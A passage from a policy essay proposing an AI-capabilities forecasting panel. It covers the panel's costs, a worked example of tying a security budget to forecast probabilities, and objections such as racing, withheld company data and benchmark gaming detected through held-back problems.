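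At the pace of LEAP's panellists, experts would spend about 80 minutes per quarter and superforecasters about 11 hours. Eleven hours is a lot to ask, so the organisers might have to split the questions among the superforecasters.

The institution should also set aside about one year's budget at the start. If its funding stopped, that reserve would pay two people for five years to resolve the questions still open, except the long-run ones.

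Even with a well-run programme, a funder would probably need more than a year to tell whether the panel was any good. By the end of the first year, 46 questions would have reached their deadlines, including conditional ones whose condition might not have been met. With an average correlation of 0.05 between their scores, the 46 questions would be as informative as about 14 independent ones.

### How a forecast could trigger a decision

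One tier in METR's example framework covers AI models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company should have security that stops most attackers from stealing it. A forecast can help the company decide how early to start improving its security.

Suppose the improvements take 12 months. Starting now costs $10 million more than waiting. If the company reaches the tier before the work is done, it has to pause development, which costs $50 million. It should start now if:

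probability of reaching the tier within 12 months × $50 million > $10 million

The threshold is 20%. Suppose the panel's combined forecast for the tier has a 10th percentile of 8 months, a median of 20 months and a 90th percentile of 48 months. If the probability rises in a straight line between 8 and 20 months, the company has about a 23% chance of reaching the tier within 12 months. That is above the threshold, so the company should start.

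A manager who looked only at the median would think there were eight months to spare.

The company should write the rule down before it sees the forecast. For example, it could promise to give the security team its budget within 30 days if the panel's probability passes 20%. The rule can also allow for the panel's past errors. If events the panel gave a 15% chance had happened 25% of the time over several years, a new forecast of 15% would be enough to release the budget. A regulator could use the same method to decide when to hire specialists, whose recruitment can also take many months.

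### Objections

Some people worry that forecasts of rapid progress will encourage companies to race. A company that expects a rival to reach a milestone next year may cut corners to get there first. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and the companies discussed clauses that might let a developer go further if a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, but a public forecast about a rival could help a company argue that its circumstances qualified.

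Keeping forecasts secret wouldn't remove this risk, because companies make their own. Google DeepMind already uses the method behind the capabilities index to understand its internal models, and one of its researchers told Epoch AI that colleagues were trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities. Public forecasts mostly help people who don't have that information, including regulators. The institution could still reduce the risk by publishing forecasts for the whole industry and by not asking which technical method is most likely to produce a breakthrough.

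A second problem is that companies control much of the data. If a question becomes void whenever a company refuses to publish a number, the company can cancel any question it dislikes. The disputes board should be able to use the best outside estimate instead, and the yearly report should list every refusal. Some measurements don't need a company's permission. For example, Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres using satellite images and building permits.

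Officials may also ignore the probabilities, as many did even after IARPA's tournaments had shown that the forecasts were good, so better accuracy alone won't fix this. It would probably help more if officials chose some of the questions themselves and said beforehand what they would do with the answers. If an agency can't name any decision that a forecast might change, the institution should work on a different question.

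Finally, companies may train their models to do well on a benchmark because it appears in a well-known forecast. Benchmark designers can keep some problems secret to detect this. FrontierMath's Tier 4 had 50 problems: two public ones, 20 that Epoch AI held back, and 28 others. If a model did much better on those 28 than on the 20 held back, that would suggest it had an unfair advantage on the 28.

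But with so few problems, the check can detect only large differences. For a model that solves about 80% of such problems, the gap would have to be roughly 23 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Larger secret sets would help, as would questions about things harder to game, such as how much customers pay for AI or whether experienced staff would accept its work.
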